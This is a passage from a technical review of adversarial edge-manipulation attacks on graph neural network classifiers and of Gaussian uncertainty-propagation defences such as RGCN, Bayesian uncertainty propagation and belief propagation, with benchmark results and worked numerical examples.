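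The resulting errors are confident partly because the attack's objective has no cutoff at zero, where the label flips. After the flip, the algorithm uses the rest of its budget to widen the wrong class's lead. In the worked example, changing two edges flips the label with 0.77 confidence, and changing a third raises the confidence to 0.88.

Two rules are meant to keep the changes unnoticeable. The first permits only changes that leave the distribution of links per node almost indistinguishable from the original in a statistical test. The second permits adding a word to a paper only if that word often appears alongside words the paper already has. Without this second rule, the attack added words such as "david" to papers on neural networks, whereas with it the attack added words like "probabilistic" and "bayesian". Neither rule checks whether a new edge joins two papers that have anything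 in common.

The main experiments used 40 targets in each of five random splits: the ten correctly classified nodes with the highest margins, the ten with the lowest, and 20 random ones. The attack could make two more changes than the target had links, and the GCN was then retrained on the altered graph. PolBlogs is a graph of links between American political blogs. The table gives the share of targets that the GCN still classified correctly.

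| Graph | No attack | Nettack on the target itself | Nettack through five neighbours | Random edges to other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 90% | 1% | 67% | 61% |
| Citeseer | 88% | 2% | 62% | 60% |
| PolBlogs | 93% | 6% | 86% | 36% |

Even targets with more than 100 links were still classified correctly only 5% of the time, mostly because the budget of allowed changes grew with the number of links. The result is therefore only weak evidence against the idea that many neighbours protect a node. In the worked example, the node with 20 neighbours is misclassified after eight added links, and this rule would allow 22 changes.

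Nettack did not need access to the whole graph either. A direct attack still did considerable damage with only the 10% nearest to the target, while an attack through neighbours needed about 75%.

### How confident the errors were

Those results count wrong labels but don't measure how certain the model was of them. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data*, measured the margin between the predicted probabilities. They again chose 40 targets using Nettack's selection procedure and retrained the GCN after each attack.

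Before the attack, the average margin was 0.69 on Cora-ML and 0.64 on Citeseer. After Nettack it was −0.84 and −0.79, and only one target in 40 on each graph was still classified correctly. A margin of −0.84 means the wrong class has a probability of at least 0.84. On average, the wrong class therefore had a larger lead after the attack than the right class had before it. Three other attacks gave similar averages, from −0.78 to −0.90. Margins varied between nodes, with a spread of about 0.34 around the Nettack average on Cora-ML, so some errors were much less confident than others.

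In one extreme case, Wu and colleagues used Nettack to attack the Cora-ML node with the highest predicted probability for its true class. The GCN then misclassified the node with confidence 0.998, even though GNNs tend to be underconfident on citation graphs as a whole.

The individual changes look much like those in the worked example. Wu and colleagues compared papers by the Jaccard index, the number of words two papers share divided by the number that appear in either. For one target with three neighbours, Nettack removed the link to a fairly similar paper, with an index of 0.11, and added links to two papers that shared no words with the target. The attacks they studied added edges more often than they removed them, and the new neighbours usually differed from the target in both features and label.

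### A larger test of undefended models

The early experiments used few targets and models with fixed settings. In 2026, Ngo and colleagues reran seven attacks under common rules on six graphs: Cora, Citeseer, PubMed, the heterophilic graphs Squirrel and Chameleon, and OGB-arXiv, a citation graph of 169,343 computer-science papers. The benchmark took 453,461 training runs, 354,501 to tune the models and the rest to test the attacks. It also covers defended models, and the defenses reduced the damage on average.

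For most graphs, they repeated each test three times on each of five random splits, with 10% of the nodes for training and 10% for validation. Each run had 50 targets, all correctly classified beforehand: ten with the most links, ten with the fewest, ten with the highest margins, ten with the lowest, and ten at random. The attacks were gray-box. These are the shares of targets that a tuned but undefended GCN misclassified after a Nettack attack:

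| Edges changed | Cora, evasion | Cora, poisoning | Citeseer, evasion | Citeseer, poisoning | PubMed, evasion | PubMed, poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.6% | 33.5% | 28.1% | 36.4% | 33.7% | 34.1% |
| 2 | 49.6% | 51.9% | 45.3% | 51.7% | 55.7% | 54.8% |
| 3 | 56.8% | 58.7% | 49.9% | 55.9% | 57.5% | 57.5% |
| 4 | 62.1% | 62.1% | 58.9% | 62.3% | 58.7% | 58.4% |
| 5 | 63.7% | 63.1% | 59.7% | 63.3% | 58.7% | 58.4% |

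Most of the rise in the attack's success rates comes from the first two changed edges, and the rates then level off near 60%. A crude attack that needs no model adds a link to a well-connected node or removes a link to an influential neighbour, with some randomness in the choice. It flipped the predictions for 13% of the Cora targets with one edge and 32% with five.

Poisoning did somewhat more harm than evasion at small budgets. With one changed edge, Nettack's average success rate across the three citation graphs and four undefended models was 27.8% under evasion and 32.5% under poisoning, although on PubMed it fell from 31.0% to 30.1%. The benchmark used the same altered graph for both tests and retrained the model for the poisoning test. Some of the difference may come from retraining itself, because the original model classified every target correctly and a newly trained one could miss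 a few borderline nodes even without an attack.

#### Links and the choice of targets

Attacks succeeded much more often on nodes with few links. Ngo and colleagues averaged the results of three strong evasion attacks over the four undefended models and grouped the Cora targets by their number of links. The misclassification rate was 88% for nodes with one link, 65% for four, 50% for eight and 18% for fifteen. The decline was uneven, with 29% at nine links and 47% at twelve, and the estimates for well-connected nodes varied widely. These rates are far above the averages for one changed edge, so the attacks were presumably allowed to change more edges.

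Ngo and colleagues conclude that Nettack's usual way of selecting targets overstates how fragile GNNs are. It selects nodes by their margins and ignores how many links they have, so it tends to include few well-connected nodes. Selecting targets by their number of links instead lowered the attacks' success by 9.8 percentage points on average, and by 15 points on PubMed.

Their own sample is skewed the other way, toward well-connected nodes. A fifth of their targets are the best-connected nodes, which are rare in a graph like Cora, where the average paper has four links. Neither sample gives the risk for a typical node. The different mix of targets and the smaller budgets also explain much of the gap between the 99% failure rate on Cora-ML in 2018 and the 64% on Cora in 2026.

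Having many neighbours gives a node little protection when those neighbours disagree. Suppose the node with 20 neighbours receives +2 from ten of them and −2 from the other ten, and its own representation again counts +2. The mean is only 0.1, and one added message of −6 flips the label. This may partly explain why nodes in Squirrel, which have dozens of links on average, were still easy to attack. A gradient-based attack called FGA flipped 62% of the GCN's targets there with a single edge. Nettack flipped only 2%, so a model that resists one attack can still be vulnerable to another.

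#### Larger graphs

On OGB-arXiv, only three of the seven attacks and two of the undefended models finished within the 120-hour limit. Some attacks ran out of memory because they compute a gradient for every possible pair of nodes. These results lead Ngo and colleagues to doubt that current attacks are practical on real networks, since OGB-arXiv is small by industry standards.

That doubt is more about particular algorithms than about whether the models are safe. SGA, which searches only the part of the graph around its target, did finish. It flipped the GCN's predictions for 37% of targets with one edge and 59% with five, about as many as on the small graphs. On PubMed, SGA took about 18 seconds to attack 50 nodes with one edge each, while Nettack took about seven minutes.

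### Causing an error and hiding it

The worked example suggests that overconfidence makes a GNN's errors under attack look more certain without making the GNN more vulnerable. Doubling every message, so that the original ones are +4 and the added ones −12, raises the confidence before the attack from 0.88 to 0.98 and the confidence in the wrong answer from 0.77 to 0.92. Halving every message instead lowers these confidences to 0.73 and 0.65. The attacker needs exactly two edges in all three cases.

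How hard a node's prediction is to flip depends on the size of its margin relative to the messages an attacker can add. Nodes with a large relative margin are harder to flip and usually have high confidence too, so within a single model, confident predictions tend to be safer. In the benchmark, nodes with low margins were among the most vulnerable, along with nodes with few links.

Miller, Çamurcu and colleagues (2020), in *Topological Effects on Attacks Against Vertex Classification*, provide evidence that an attack can cause an error without making it confident. They varied which nodes were labelled for training. One method labelled the nodes with the most links in each class, and another chose nodes so that as many unlabelled nodes as possible had a labelled neighbour. Both made Nettack attacks harder in many settings. When the attacker could change only edges around the target's neighbours,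 flipping half the targets took 3.4 changes on Citeseer and 5.2 on Cora with randomly chosen labels. With the best-connected nodes labelled, it took about 11 on both. Tripling the number of random labels helped less, raising the figures to 6.7 and 8.5.

One or two changes were enough to make the model misclassify some targets, whichever nodes had labels. Even for these targets, the model gave the wrong classes much lower probabilities when the labelled nodes were well placed. On Cora targets with small margins, it took about 20 changes to reduce the margin as much as 10 did with random labels. The attacker caused the same error in both cases but needed more changes to make the model confident in it. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because labelling the best-connected nodes also removes them from the pool of possible targets. Miller and colleagues also found that large-margin targets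 started with smaller margins under the new methods, so one drawback was lower confidence before any attack.

High confidence after the flip matters because many systems act on it. If people review only predictions with confidence below 0.75, they miss the error at 0.77 in the worked example. Raising the threshold to 0.8 catches it, but also sends them the correct prediction at 0.79 for the attacked node with 20 neighbours. Halving every message lowers the error's confidence to 0.65, below the original threshold of 0.75, but the correct prediction the model would have made without an attack also falls below that threshold, at 0.73.

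Wu and colleagues make the same connection to human review. Their defence deletes edges between papers that share no words, and it raised accuracy on Nettack's Cora-ML targets from 2.5% to 60% and the average margin from −0.84 to 0.24. They argue that the remaining errors were therefore less confident and more likely to get a manual check. Testing this would require the margins of the misclassified nodes alone, since most of the rise in the average could come from nodes whose labels the defence corrected. The errors would average about −0.43 if the correct nodes had margins of 0.69, as before the attack, but they would be as confident as they were without the defence if the correct nodes had margins of 0.96.

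### Evidence from deployed systems

The practical argument for worrying about hidden errors rests mostly on fraud detection. *The Confidence Trap* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about attacks that change a model's confidence and keep the label, but it also describes a fraudster who links an account to highly trusted ones, so that the model classifies it as legitimate with high confidence and no one investigates. The scenario is plausible but hypothetical, as is the credit-scoring example from Jin and colleagues. Zügner and colleagues note that fraudsters often manipulate online reviews and product websites. This shows that fraudsters have a motive and some ability to plant false data, but not that anyone has fooled a working GNN this way.

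None of these studies reports an attack on a deployed system. The experiments use citation graphs, political blogs and Wikipedia pages, where adding an edge takes the researcher no effort. In a payment network, a false edge might require a real transfer or the cooperation of another account holder, and the bank might check other signals before it acts on the model's output. The experiments show that changing a few edges can produce confident errors in undefended GNNs, but they do not estimate how often this happens in practice or how many such errors get past human review.

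## Passing means and variances between nodes: Gaussian schemes

Gaussian schemes send a mean and a variance along each edge, instead of the single vector a point-estimate model sends, so every message includes a measure of its reliability. When an attacker adds an edge, the effect on a node's variance depends on how the scheme computes that variance.

### The rule for adding Gaussians

Take independent messages $x_1, \dots, x_n$, where $x_j$ is Gaussian with mean $\mu_j$ and variance $v_j$, and give each a fixed weight $w_j$. Their weighted sum is also Gaussian:

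$$\sum_j w_j x_j \;\sim\; \mathcal{N}\Bigl(\sum_j w_j\mu_j,\; \sum_j w_j^2 v_j\Bigr)$$

The variance uses squared weights because halving a message halves its deviations from the mean, and variance is the average squared deviation.

In the running example, a node of class A averages its own +2 with +2 from each of two neighbours, and an attacker then adds two edges that carry −6 each. Suppose every message has variance 1. Before the attack, each weight is 1/3, so the mean is 2 and the variance is 3 × (1/3)², or 0.33. After the attack, each weight is 1/5, so the mean falls to −1.2, which flips the label, and the variance falls to 5 × (1/5)², or 0.20.

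The variance formula uses the weights and variances of the messages, but not the differences between their means. Two independent readings of the same quantity, each with variance 1, would almost never lie 8 apart, since their difference has a standard deviation of only 1.4. Yet the formula would still give a variance of 0.20 if all five messages had a mean of +2. A GCN's link-count weights change the numbers but not the direction. If every neighbour has a link count of 4, the variance falls from 0.28 to 0.24.

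Variances of this size also have little effect on confidence. Averaging the predicted probability over the Gaussian lowers confidence in class A from 0.88 to 0.87 before the attack, and confidence in class B from 0.77 to 0.76 after it.

### RGCN, layer by layer

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) built RGCN on this rule in *Robust Graph Convolutional Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*. They reasoned that attackers tend to connect nodes from different communities, and that variances could absorb the effect of these unusual changes.

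Each node has a mean vector $\mu_i$ and a variance vector $v_i$, with one variance per coordinate. The input features $x_i$ are ordinary numbers, so the first layer has to create the Gaussians from them:

$$\mu_i^{(1)} = \mathrm{ELU}\bigl(x_i W_\mu^{(0)}\bigr), \qquad v_i^{(1)} = \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(x_i W_v^{(0)}\bigr)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so the variances cannot become negative. ELU is similar but allows limited negative values, so it is used for the means, which can be negative. The means and variances have separate weight matrices.

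The next layer collects messages from the node and its neighbours. It first gives each sender $j$ a weight that shrinks as the sender's variance grows:

$$\alpha_j = \exp(-\gamma v_j)$$

With γ = 1, the value used in the experiments, a variance of 0 gives a weight of 1, a variance of 1 gives 0.37 and a variance of 5 gives 0.007. A larger γ reduces the weight of uncertain neighbours further. Zhu and colleagues found that too large a value lowers accuracy, probably because it also blocks messages along genuine edges.

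The means and variances then pass along the edges:

$$\mu_i^{(l+1)} = \mathrm{ELU}\Bigl(\sum_j \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{d_i d_j}}\,(\mu_j^{(l)} \odot \alpha_j^{(l)})\,W_\mu^{(l)}\Bigr)$$

$$v_i^{(l+1)} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_j \tfrac{1}{d_i d_j}\,(v_j^{(l)} \odot \alpha_j^{(l)} \odot \alpha_j^{(l)})\,W_v^{(l)}\Bigr)$$

The symbol ⊙ means coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication. Inside the brackets, the sums follow the Gaussian rule, with the weights squared for the variances. Unlike the weights in most attention mechanisms, the α's don't add up to a fixed total, so every message shrinks if all variances rise.

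After the last layer, the model draws a random vector for each node, $z_i = \mu_i + \varepsilon\sqrt{v_i}$, where ε is standard Gaussian noise. A softmax then turns $z_i$ into class probabilities. This form lets training adjust the means and variances by ordinary gradient descent.

The loss has three parts. The first is cross-entropy, the usual penalty for giving the true class a low probability. The second pulls the first-layer Gaussians towards mean 0 and variance 1, with a penalty per coordinate of

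$$\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(v + \mu^2 - 1 - \ln v\bigr)$$

The third keeps the first layer's weights small. The second and third parts each have a coefficient of only 0.0005.

No term in this loss identifies suspicious nodes or edges. Cross-entropy is a convex function of the logits, so adding zero-mean noise to them can only raise its average, even for a node that the model misclassifies. The sampling step therefore pushes the final variances down everywhere. A large variance in an earlier layer can help fit the labels mainly by reducing the weight of a node whose messages are misleading. The model could plausibly learn which nodes are unreliable this way, but it would learn this from the training graph, not from attacks.

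RGCN aims at the first of the three benefits, keeping labels correct under attack, and it did this better than a GCN in its original tests. The design is still in use. *Robust and Generalizable GNN Fine-Tuning via Uncertainty-aware Adapter Learning* (2025) adds a small module to a pretrained GNN and computes means and variances with two separate sets of weights. *Embracing Aleatoric Uncertainty in Medical Multimodal Learning with Missing Modalities* (2026) gives Gaussian distributions to edges as well as nodes. It gives more weight to messages with low uncertainty and combines their variances by the rule for independent Gaussians.

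### Where RGCN departs from the exact rule

The rule for sums requires independent messages, and Zhu and colleagues state that they assume independence to keep the computation tractable. On a graph, neighbours often share neighbours, and this overlap makes the propagated variance too small. Suppose two nodes each average their own value with that of a common third node, and all three original values have variance 1. Each average has variance 0.5. If a target node then averages the two, the independent rule gives a variance of 0.25, but the correct value is 0.375 because the third node's noise enters both averages.

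Another departure is that RGCN uses separate matrices for the means and the variances. If a layer multiplies a value by 3, its variance should grow by a factor of 9. In general, when the coordinates are independent, the matrix for the variances should contain the squares of the entries in the matrix for the means. RGCN learns $W_v$ separately, so it could triple a value while reducing its variance. The numbers in $v_i$ are therefore learned scores that the model uses as variances, and they need not describe the spread of anything the means represent.

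The nonlinear functions cause a similar problem. ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, turns a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 into a distribution with mean 0.40 and variance 0.34. Applying ReLU separately to the mean and the variance gives 0 and 1 instead. RGCN uses ELU for its means but has the same problem. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the exact step is intractable and present theirs as an alternative.

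Some newer methods drop the assumption that nodes vary independently. *A Unified Uncertainty Representation for Graph Neural Networks via Doubly-Spectral Stochastic Expansion* (2026) writes every node's representation as a sum of polynomials in one shared Gaussian variable and needs no sampling. In the simplest case, where each message in the running example is its mean plus the same noise, averaging cancels none of the noise, and the variance stays at 1 before and after the attack. Xu and Markovich (2025), in *Uncertainty Estimation on Graphs with Structure Informed Stochastic Partial Differential Equations*, instead add noise whose smoothness across the graph they can control, and they tested their model on detecting data unlike the training data. Modelling correlations between nodes avoids some false certainty, but it does not by itself make the variance respond to conflicting messages.

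### Why a new edge cannot change the first variance

The first-layer variance depends only on the node's own features and the learned weights:

$$v_i^{(1)} = \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(x_i W_v^{(0)}\bigr)$$

The adjacency matrix does not appear in this variance. An evasion attack that only adds or deletes edges changes neither $x_i$ nor $W_v^{(0)}$, so it leaves each node's variance unchanged. The weight $\alpha_i^{(1)}$ also stays the same, because it depends only on the variance.

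Zhu and colleagues nevertheless report that the average first-layer variance of attacked nodes rose as Nettack changed more edges, and present this as evidence that variances absorb the attack. These were poisoning attacks, so the model was retrained on each altered graph. Since the attacks changed edges and not features, the whole increase must have come from different learned weights. All nodes share those weights, so the variances of other nodes may well have risen too, but the plot covers only attacked nodes.

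Variances in later layers can respond to a new edge, because the update sums over neighbours. But they change according to the rule for sums and may well fall, as in the running example. There may also be few such layers. Zhu and colleagues used two layers, and if the fully connected first layer is one of them, as their pseudocode suggests, the model passes messages only once.

The weight $\alpha_j$ also depends only on the sender. If the attacker links a class A paper to a typical class B paper, the class B paper has the same $\alpha$ at the false edge as at its genuine ones. RGCN can down-weight a node with unusual features on all its edges, but it does not measure whether an individual edge is plausible. Distributions on edges, as in the 2026 medical model, could in principle provide such a measure.

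### Bayesian uncertainty propagation

*Uncertainty Propagation in Node Classification* (Xu, Lawrence and colleagues, 2022) starts from the idea that a node with more neighbours has more evidence and should be less uncertain. The obvious design, a second GCN that passes variances instead of means, doesn't guarantee this. If a node has three neighbours, each with a link count of 2, and every node has variance 1, ordinary unsquared GCN weights raise the node's variance to 1/4 + 3/√8, or about 1.31.

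Their method, Bayesian uncertainty propagation (BUP), borrows a formula from Gaussian processes, which treat a set of unknown values as jointly Gaussian. In a Gaussian process, observing some values reduces the variance of a correlated one:

$$\mathrm{var}(y_*) = k_{**} - k_*^{\top}K^{-1}k_*$$

Here $k_{**}$ is the variance before the observations, $k_*$ contains the covariances between the unknown value and the observed ones, and $K$ contains the covariances among the observed values.

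BUP applies the formula to a node and its neighbours in each layer. It treats the neighbours as uncorrelated with one another and sets the covariance between node i and neighbour j to

$$\mathrm{cov}(i,j) = \frac{\sqrt{v_i v_j}}{\sqrt{\lambda d_i d_j}}$$

where λ controls the strength of the correlation. The matrix of the neighbours' variances is then diagonal, so the reduction is a simple sum:

$$v_i - \sum_{j}\frac{\mathrm{cov}(i,j)^2}{v_j} \;=\; v_i - \sum_j \frac{v_i v_j}{\lambda d_i d_j v_j} \;=\; v_i\Bigl(1 - \frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_{j}\frac{1}{d_i d_j}\Bigr)$$

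In Xu and colleagues' equations, the neighbours' variances cancel, so a node's new variance depends on its own previous variance, the link counts and a learned matrix applied between layers. This contradicts their statement that a node becomes more uncertain when its neighbours are more uncertain about their messages.

In the running example, if λ = 1 and every neighbour has a link count of 4, the rule multiplies the target's variance by 0.83 before the attack and by 0.80 after it, whatever the messages contain. Adding a neighbour can also raise the variance. If both original neighbours have a link count of 2, the factor is 0.67, and adding an edge to a hub with a link count of 100 raises it to 0.75.

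Unlike RGCN, BUP has a loss that can reward a large variance when the model is wrong. Suppose the true class has mean score $m_*$ and variance $v_*$, and another class has mean $m_c$ and variance $v_c$. The probability that the true class has the higher score is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{m_* - m_c}{\sqrt{v_* + v_c}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. The simplified version of the loss multiplies these probabilities over all wrong classes and takes the negative logarithm. If the true class leads by 2 and the variances add up to 1, the probability is 0.98. If they add up to 4, it falls to 0.84. But if the true class trails by 2, the same increase in variance raises the probability from 0.02 to 0.16. Training therefore has a reason to give labelled nodes that the model gets wrong a large variance.

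On unattacked graphs, the method was much better calibrated than an uncorrected GCN. With 20 labels per class on Cora, its ECE was 6.8%, compared with 20.1% for the GCN, and accuracy was nearly the same (78.6% and 79.1%). On Citeseer, its ECE was 8.0%, compared with 20.2%, but its accuracy was almost three points lower. These comparisons are between whole models, so they don't separate the effect of the variance rule from that of the new loss. Fitting a single temperature also achieves much of this improvement in calibration. Huang and colleagues reached an ECE of 4.9% on Cora that way, though with a different data split.

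Xu and colleagues also removed one class from the training data and tested the Cora model on nodes of that class. With 20 labels per class, the average confidence was 0.60 on these nodes and 0.74 on nodes of classes seen in training. They point out that the learned uncertainty falls as nodes gain neighbours, but this is weak support for the method because the rule already contains the link counts.

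The BUP paper does not test the method under attack. BUP's variances do not change how much weight each neighbour's mean receives, so the most direct benefit it could offer is well-calibrated confidence. An added edge affects the variance rule only through link counts, which don't show whether the new neighbour conflicts with the old ones.

### Propagating moments through a trained network

RGCN and BUP learn their variances. *Robustness and Generalization in Uncertainty-Aware Message Passing Neural Networks* (Chernikova, Laber and colleagues, 2026) instead starts with known uncertainty in the node features, such as measurement error, and calculates how it spreads through an existing network. It tracks the mean and covariance of the distribution. The covariance matrix Σ records how much each value varies and how it varies with every other value, including values at other nodes.

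A graph convolution has two linear steps, mixing neighbours and multiplying by the weight matrix. If one writes either step as a matrix $M$ that acts on the values of all nodes at once, then

$$\mu \to M\mu, \qquad \Sigma \to M\Sigma M^{\top}$$

These updates are exact. They reduce to the rule for independent sums when Σ is diagonal. In the earlier example with a shared neighbour, they give the correct variance of 0.375 because Σ includes the covariance between the two averages.

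The activation function is harder because a nonlinear function of a Gaussian is generally not Gaussian. Chernikova and colleagues approximate the function near the mean by a Taylor expansion. For an activation function $f$, the first-order version gives

$$\mu_i \to f(\mu_i), \qquad \Sigma_{ij} \to f'(\mu_i)\,f'(\mu_j)\,\Sigma_{ij}$$

and the second-order version corrects the mean for the function's curvature:

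$$\mu_i \to f(\mu_i) + \tfrac{1}{2}f''(\mu_i)\,\Sigma_{ii}$$

For example, the function tanh flattens out for large inputs. When its input is Gaussian with mean 1 and variance 0.25, the true mean of the output is 0.69. The first-order formula gives 0.76 and the second-order formula gives 0.68. The true variance of the output is 0.062. The first-order formula gives 0.044, and a second-order formula, which uses a property of Gaussians to express fourth moments through variances, gives 0.057.

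Zhang and Ching's pseudo-Taylor polynomial expansion replaces the derivatives at the mean with coefficients derived for each activation function. One can also expand the whole network at once instead of layer by layer. To first order, this gives the covariance $J\Sigma J^{\top}$, where $J$ contains the derivatives of all outputs with respect to all inputs.

Chernikova and colleagues compared these methods with the results of running 10,000 random draws of the features through the network. The pseudo-Taylor method was usually the closest, but it did poorly with the sigmoid function and sometimes failed to produce a result with ReLU. Second-order methods were not always more accurate than first-order ones. On the Wisconsin dataset, with a two-layer ReLU network, the first-order error was 2.2 and the second-order errors were between 3.1 and 3.6. The likely reason is ReLU's sharp corner at zero.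 They replaced ReLU with a smooth curve whose second derivative is large near zero and almost zero elsewhere, so the curvature at one point is a poor guide to the rest of the function.

The relative speed of the methods depended on the size of the graph. On Cornell, with 183 nodes, sampling a three-layer network took 22 seconds, and each of the expansions took at most 3. On Cora, sampling took 758 seconds, the layer-by-layer Taylor expansions took about 1,830, and the first-order expansion of the whole network took 40. A full covariance matrix is slow to compute on a large graph because its size grows with the square of the number of values. Eight values for each of Cora's 2,708 nodes give a matrix with about 470 million entries.

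Of the three methods, this one follows the mathematics of uncertainty most closely, but it assumes that the graph is correct. If an attacker adds an edge, the mixing matrix changes and the method propagates the feature noise through the altered graph as if the edge were genuine. In the running example it would again give 0.20. The mean and variance of each logit do allow probabilistic certificates against small feature changes, which is the main purpose of calculating them.

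### Gaussian random fields

Another approach begins with a probability distribution over the whole graph and derives the message passing from it. Jia and Benson (2021), in *A Unifying Generative Model for Graph Learning Algorithms*, use a Gaussian Markov random field, a joint Gaussian distribution in which each value depends directly only on its neighbours' values. They work with numerical outcomes, such as a person's age, and not with classes. With no features, the probability density of the outcomes $y$ is proportional to

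$$\exp\Bigl(-\tfrac{1}{2}\Bigl[H\sum_u y_u^2 + h\sum_{(u,v)\in E}\Bigl(\frac{y_u}{\sqrt{d_u}}-\frac{y_v}{\sqrt{d_v}}\Bigr)^2\Bigr]\Bigr)$$

The second sum makes large differences between neighbours unlikely, so a larger $h$ means stronger homophily. A larger $H$ means less variation in individual outcomes. In this model, $d_u$ does not include a self-link.

The precision matrix Γ of this distribution, the inverse of its covariance matrix, has nonzero entries only on the diagonal and where an edge exists. If the outcomes $y_L$ of some nodes are known, those of the remaining nodes $U$ have

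$$\text{mean} = -\Gamma_{UU}^{-1}\Gamma_{UL}\,y_L, \qquad \text{covariance} = \Gamma_{UU}^{-1}$$

Jia and Benson show that label propagation, an older algorithm that repeatedly averages known labels over neighbours, computes the mean. When the known quantities are features instead of labels, the mean is a linear version of a graph convolution. Averaging over neighbours therefore gives the best estimate under an explicit model, which also gives a variance.

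The known outcomes $y_L$ appear in the mean but not in the covariance, so for a fixed graph and fixed parameters, a node's variance is the same whether its neighbours all agree or are evenly split. If all of a node's neighbours have known outcomes, its variance in Jia and Benson's model is $1/(H+h)$, however many neighbours it has, so an attacker who adds edges to labelled nodes does not change it. Jia and Benson also mention a version without scaling by link counts, in which the variance is $1/(H+hd)$ for $d$ neighbours. With $H = h = 1$, that gives 0.33 for two neighbours and 0.20 for four, the same values as in the running example.

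### Belief propagation, where precisions add

Computing these covariances directly requires inverting a matrix with one row per unlabelled node. Gaussian belief propagation avoids this by passing messages. Ortiz, Evans and Davison (2021), in *A visual introduction to Gaussian Belief Propagation*, explain why it is convenient to describe each Gaussian by its precision, $\Lambda = 1/v$, and its information value, $\eta = \Lambda\mu$. To combine several Gaussians for the same unknown, one adds their precisions and their information values:

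$$\Lambda_i = \sum_j \Lambda_{j\to i}, \qquad \eta_i = \sum_j \eta_{j\to i}, \qquad \mu_i = \frac{\eta_i}{\Lambda_i}$$

The sums include the node's own evidence. Roboticists currently use the same update, for example in *DD-GBP* (2026), a method for coordinating several robot arms.

Suppose neighbouring values in the model differ by Gaussian noise with variance $s^2$. To form its message to node i, node j combines everything it has received except the message from i, so that i does not receive its own evidence back as if it were new. Node j adds the precisions of what it combines, which gives a variance $v_{j\setminus i}$. The noise along the edge then makes the message less certain, raising its variance to $v_{j\setminus i} + s^2$.

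On a tree, a graph without loops, one sweep of messages in each direction gives the exact means and variances. In a graph with loops, evidence can return to its source by another route. The algorithm can still run by repeating the updates, and if it converges, the means are correct. But Ortiz and colleagues note that the variances are sometimes too small.

Malioutov, Johnson and Willsky (2006), in *Walk-Sums and Belief Propagation in Gaussian Graphical Models*, explain why. In the models they call walk-summable, a node's true variance is a sum over all walks that start and end at that node, and each walk contributes the product of the partial correlations on its edges. A partial correlation measures how strongly two values are linked once all the others are known. Belief propagation counts only the walks that retrace their steps. For node 1 of a triangle, it counts the walk 1–2–1 but misses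 1–2–3–1.

The error depends on how strongly neighbours are linked. In a triangle where each node has a precision of 1 and every partial correlation is 0.3, the true variance is 1.35 and belief propagation gives 1.25. At 0.4 the values are 2.14 and 1.67, and at 0.48 they are 8.78 and 3.57.

If no partial correlation is negative, the missing walks all have positive contributions. Malioutov and colleagues prove that belief propagation then converges to the correct means and to variances that never exceed the true ones. Jia and Benson's homophily model belongs to this class because it only pulls neighbours together. On a homophilic graph, any error in the variances is therefore overconfident, and an attacker who adds edges may enlarge the error by creating new loops.

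The algorithm may not converge when a graph has both positive and negative edges. In one four-node example with a single negative edge, it stopped converging when the partial correlations reached about 0.399 in size, although the model remains valid up to 0.5.

Class labels are not Gaussian, so a Gaussian scheme for classification is an approximation even on a tree. *Belief Propagation Converges to Gaussian Distributions in Sparsely-Connected Factor Graphs* examines when such approximations are justified for underlying distributions that are far from Gaussian.

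### Weighting messages by their precision

Adding precisions gives reliable messages more influence. The combined mean is

$$\mu = \frac{\sum_j \mu_j/v_j}{\sum_j 1/v_j}$$

For independent, unbiased estimates of the same quantity, no other weighted average has a smaller variance. In the running example, if all five messages have variance 1, the weighted average is the plain mean, −1.2. If the attacker's two messages instead have variance 25, their precision is 0.04 each. The mean is then (6 − 0.48)/3.08, or 1.79, and the node keeps its label with nearly its original confidence. But if the attacker's messages have variance 0.1, their precision is 10 each and the mean is (6 − 120)/23, or −4.96, because the two false messages have far more weight than the three genuine ones.

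RGCN's exponential weights respond differently. The table compares both rules at the attacked node, with the variance of the three original messages held at 1. The RGCN values use γ = 1, with the weighted sum divided by five and the learned matrices left out.

| Variance of the attacker's messages | Mean, weighted by precision | Prediction | Mean, with RGCN's weights | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
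| 25 | 1.79 | A, 0.86 | 0.44 | A, 0.61 |
| 1 | −1.20 | B, 0.77 | −0.44 | B, 0.61 |
| 0.1 | −4.96 | B, 0.99 | −1.73 | B, 0.85 |

Both rules protect the label when the variance of the attacker's messages is high enough, above 2 for precision weighting and above about 1.7 for RGCN's weights. They differ mainly as that variance approaches zero, where precision weighting moves the mean all the way to −6 but RGCN's mean stops at −1.96 because its weight can't exceed 1. RGCN's exponential rule is therefore less dangerous when the variances are badly wrong, although it is less efficient when they are right.

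More edges also raise the threshold. With $k$ added edges, precision weighting keeps the correct label only if each false message has a variance above $k$. An attacker whose messages all have variance 25 could still cause a tie by adding 25 edges.

The benefit thus depends on the attacker being unable to set the variances or choose nodes by them. In RGCN, a sender's first-layer variance comes from its features. An attacker who knows the model can compute this variance for every node and pick class B nodes with low variance, without changing any features. An attacker who can insert new nodes can also design their features to produce a low variance. A variance from an outside source, such as a sensor's known error, would be harder to manipulate, but citation graphs have no such source.

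Even an accurate variance describes only the sending node, not the false edge linking it to the target. The edge variance $s^2$ in belief propagation limits the influence of such an edge. If $s^2$ is 1, no neighbour's message can have a variance below 1, and two attackers whose own values are known exactly can pull the target's mean no lower than −1.2 when the other messages have variance 1. The label still flips, because genuine and false edges have the same $s^2$. To preserve the correct label, the model would need to give the false edges a variance above 2. It could do so by reducing a message's precision when it lies far from the current estimate, as *A Robot Web for Distributed Many-Device Localisation* (2022) does with outlying measurements between robots.

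## Other ways to carry uncertainty over a graph

In most Gaussian schemes, a node's variance does not depend on whether its neighbours contradict one another, so an attacker's edges can leave the variance unchanged or lower it. Other methods represent uncertainty as counts of evidence, as a mixture of opinions, as disagreement between repeated predictions, or as distance from the training data. Several of these methods respond to contradictory neighbours, but they differ in which kind of uncertainty they are designed to raise.

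### Evidence as counts

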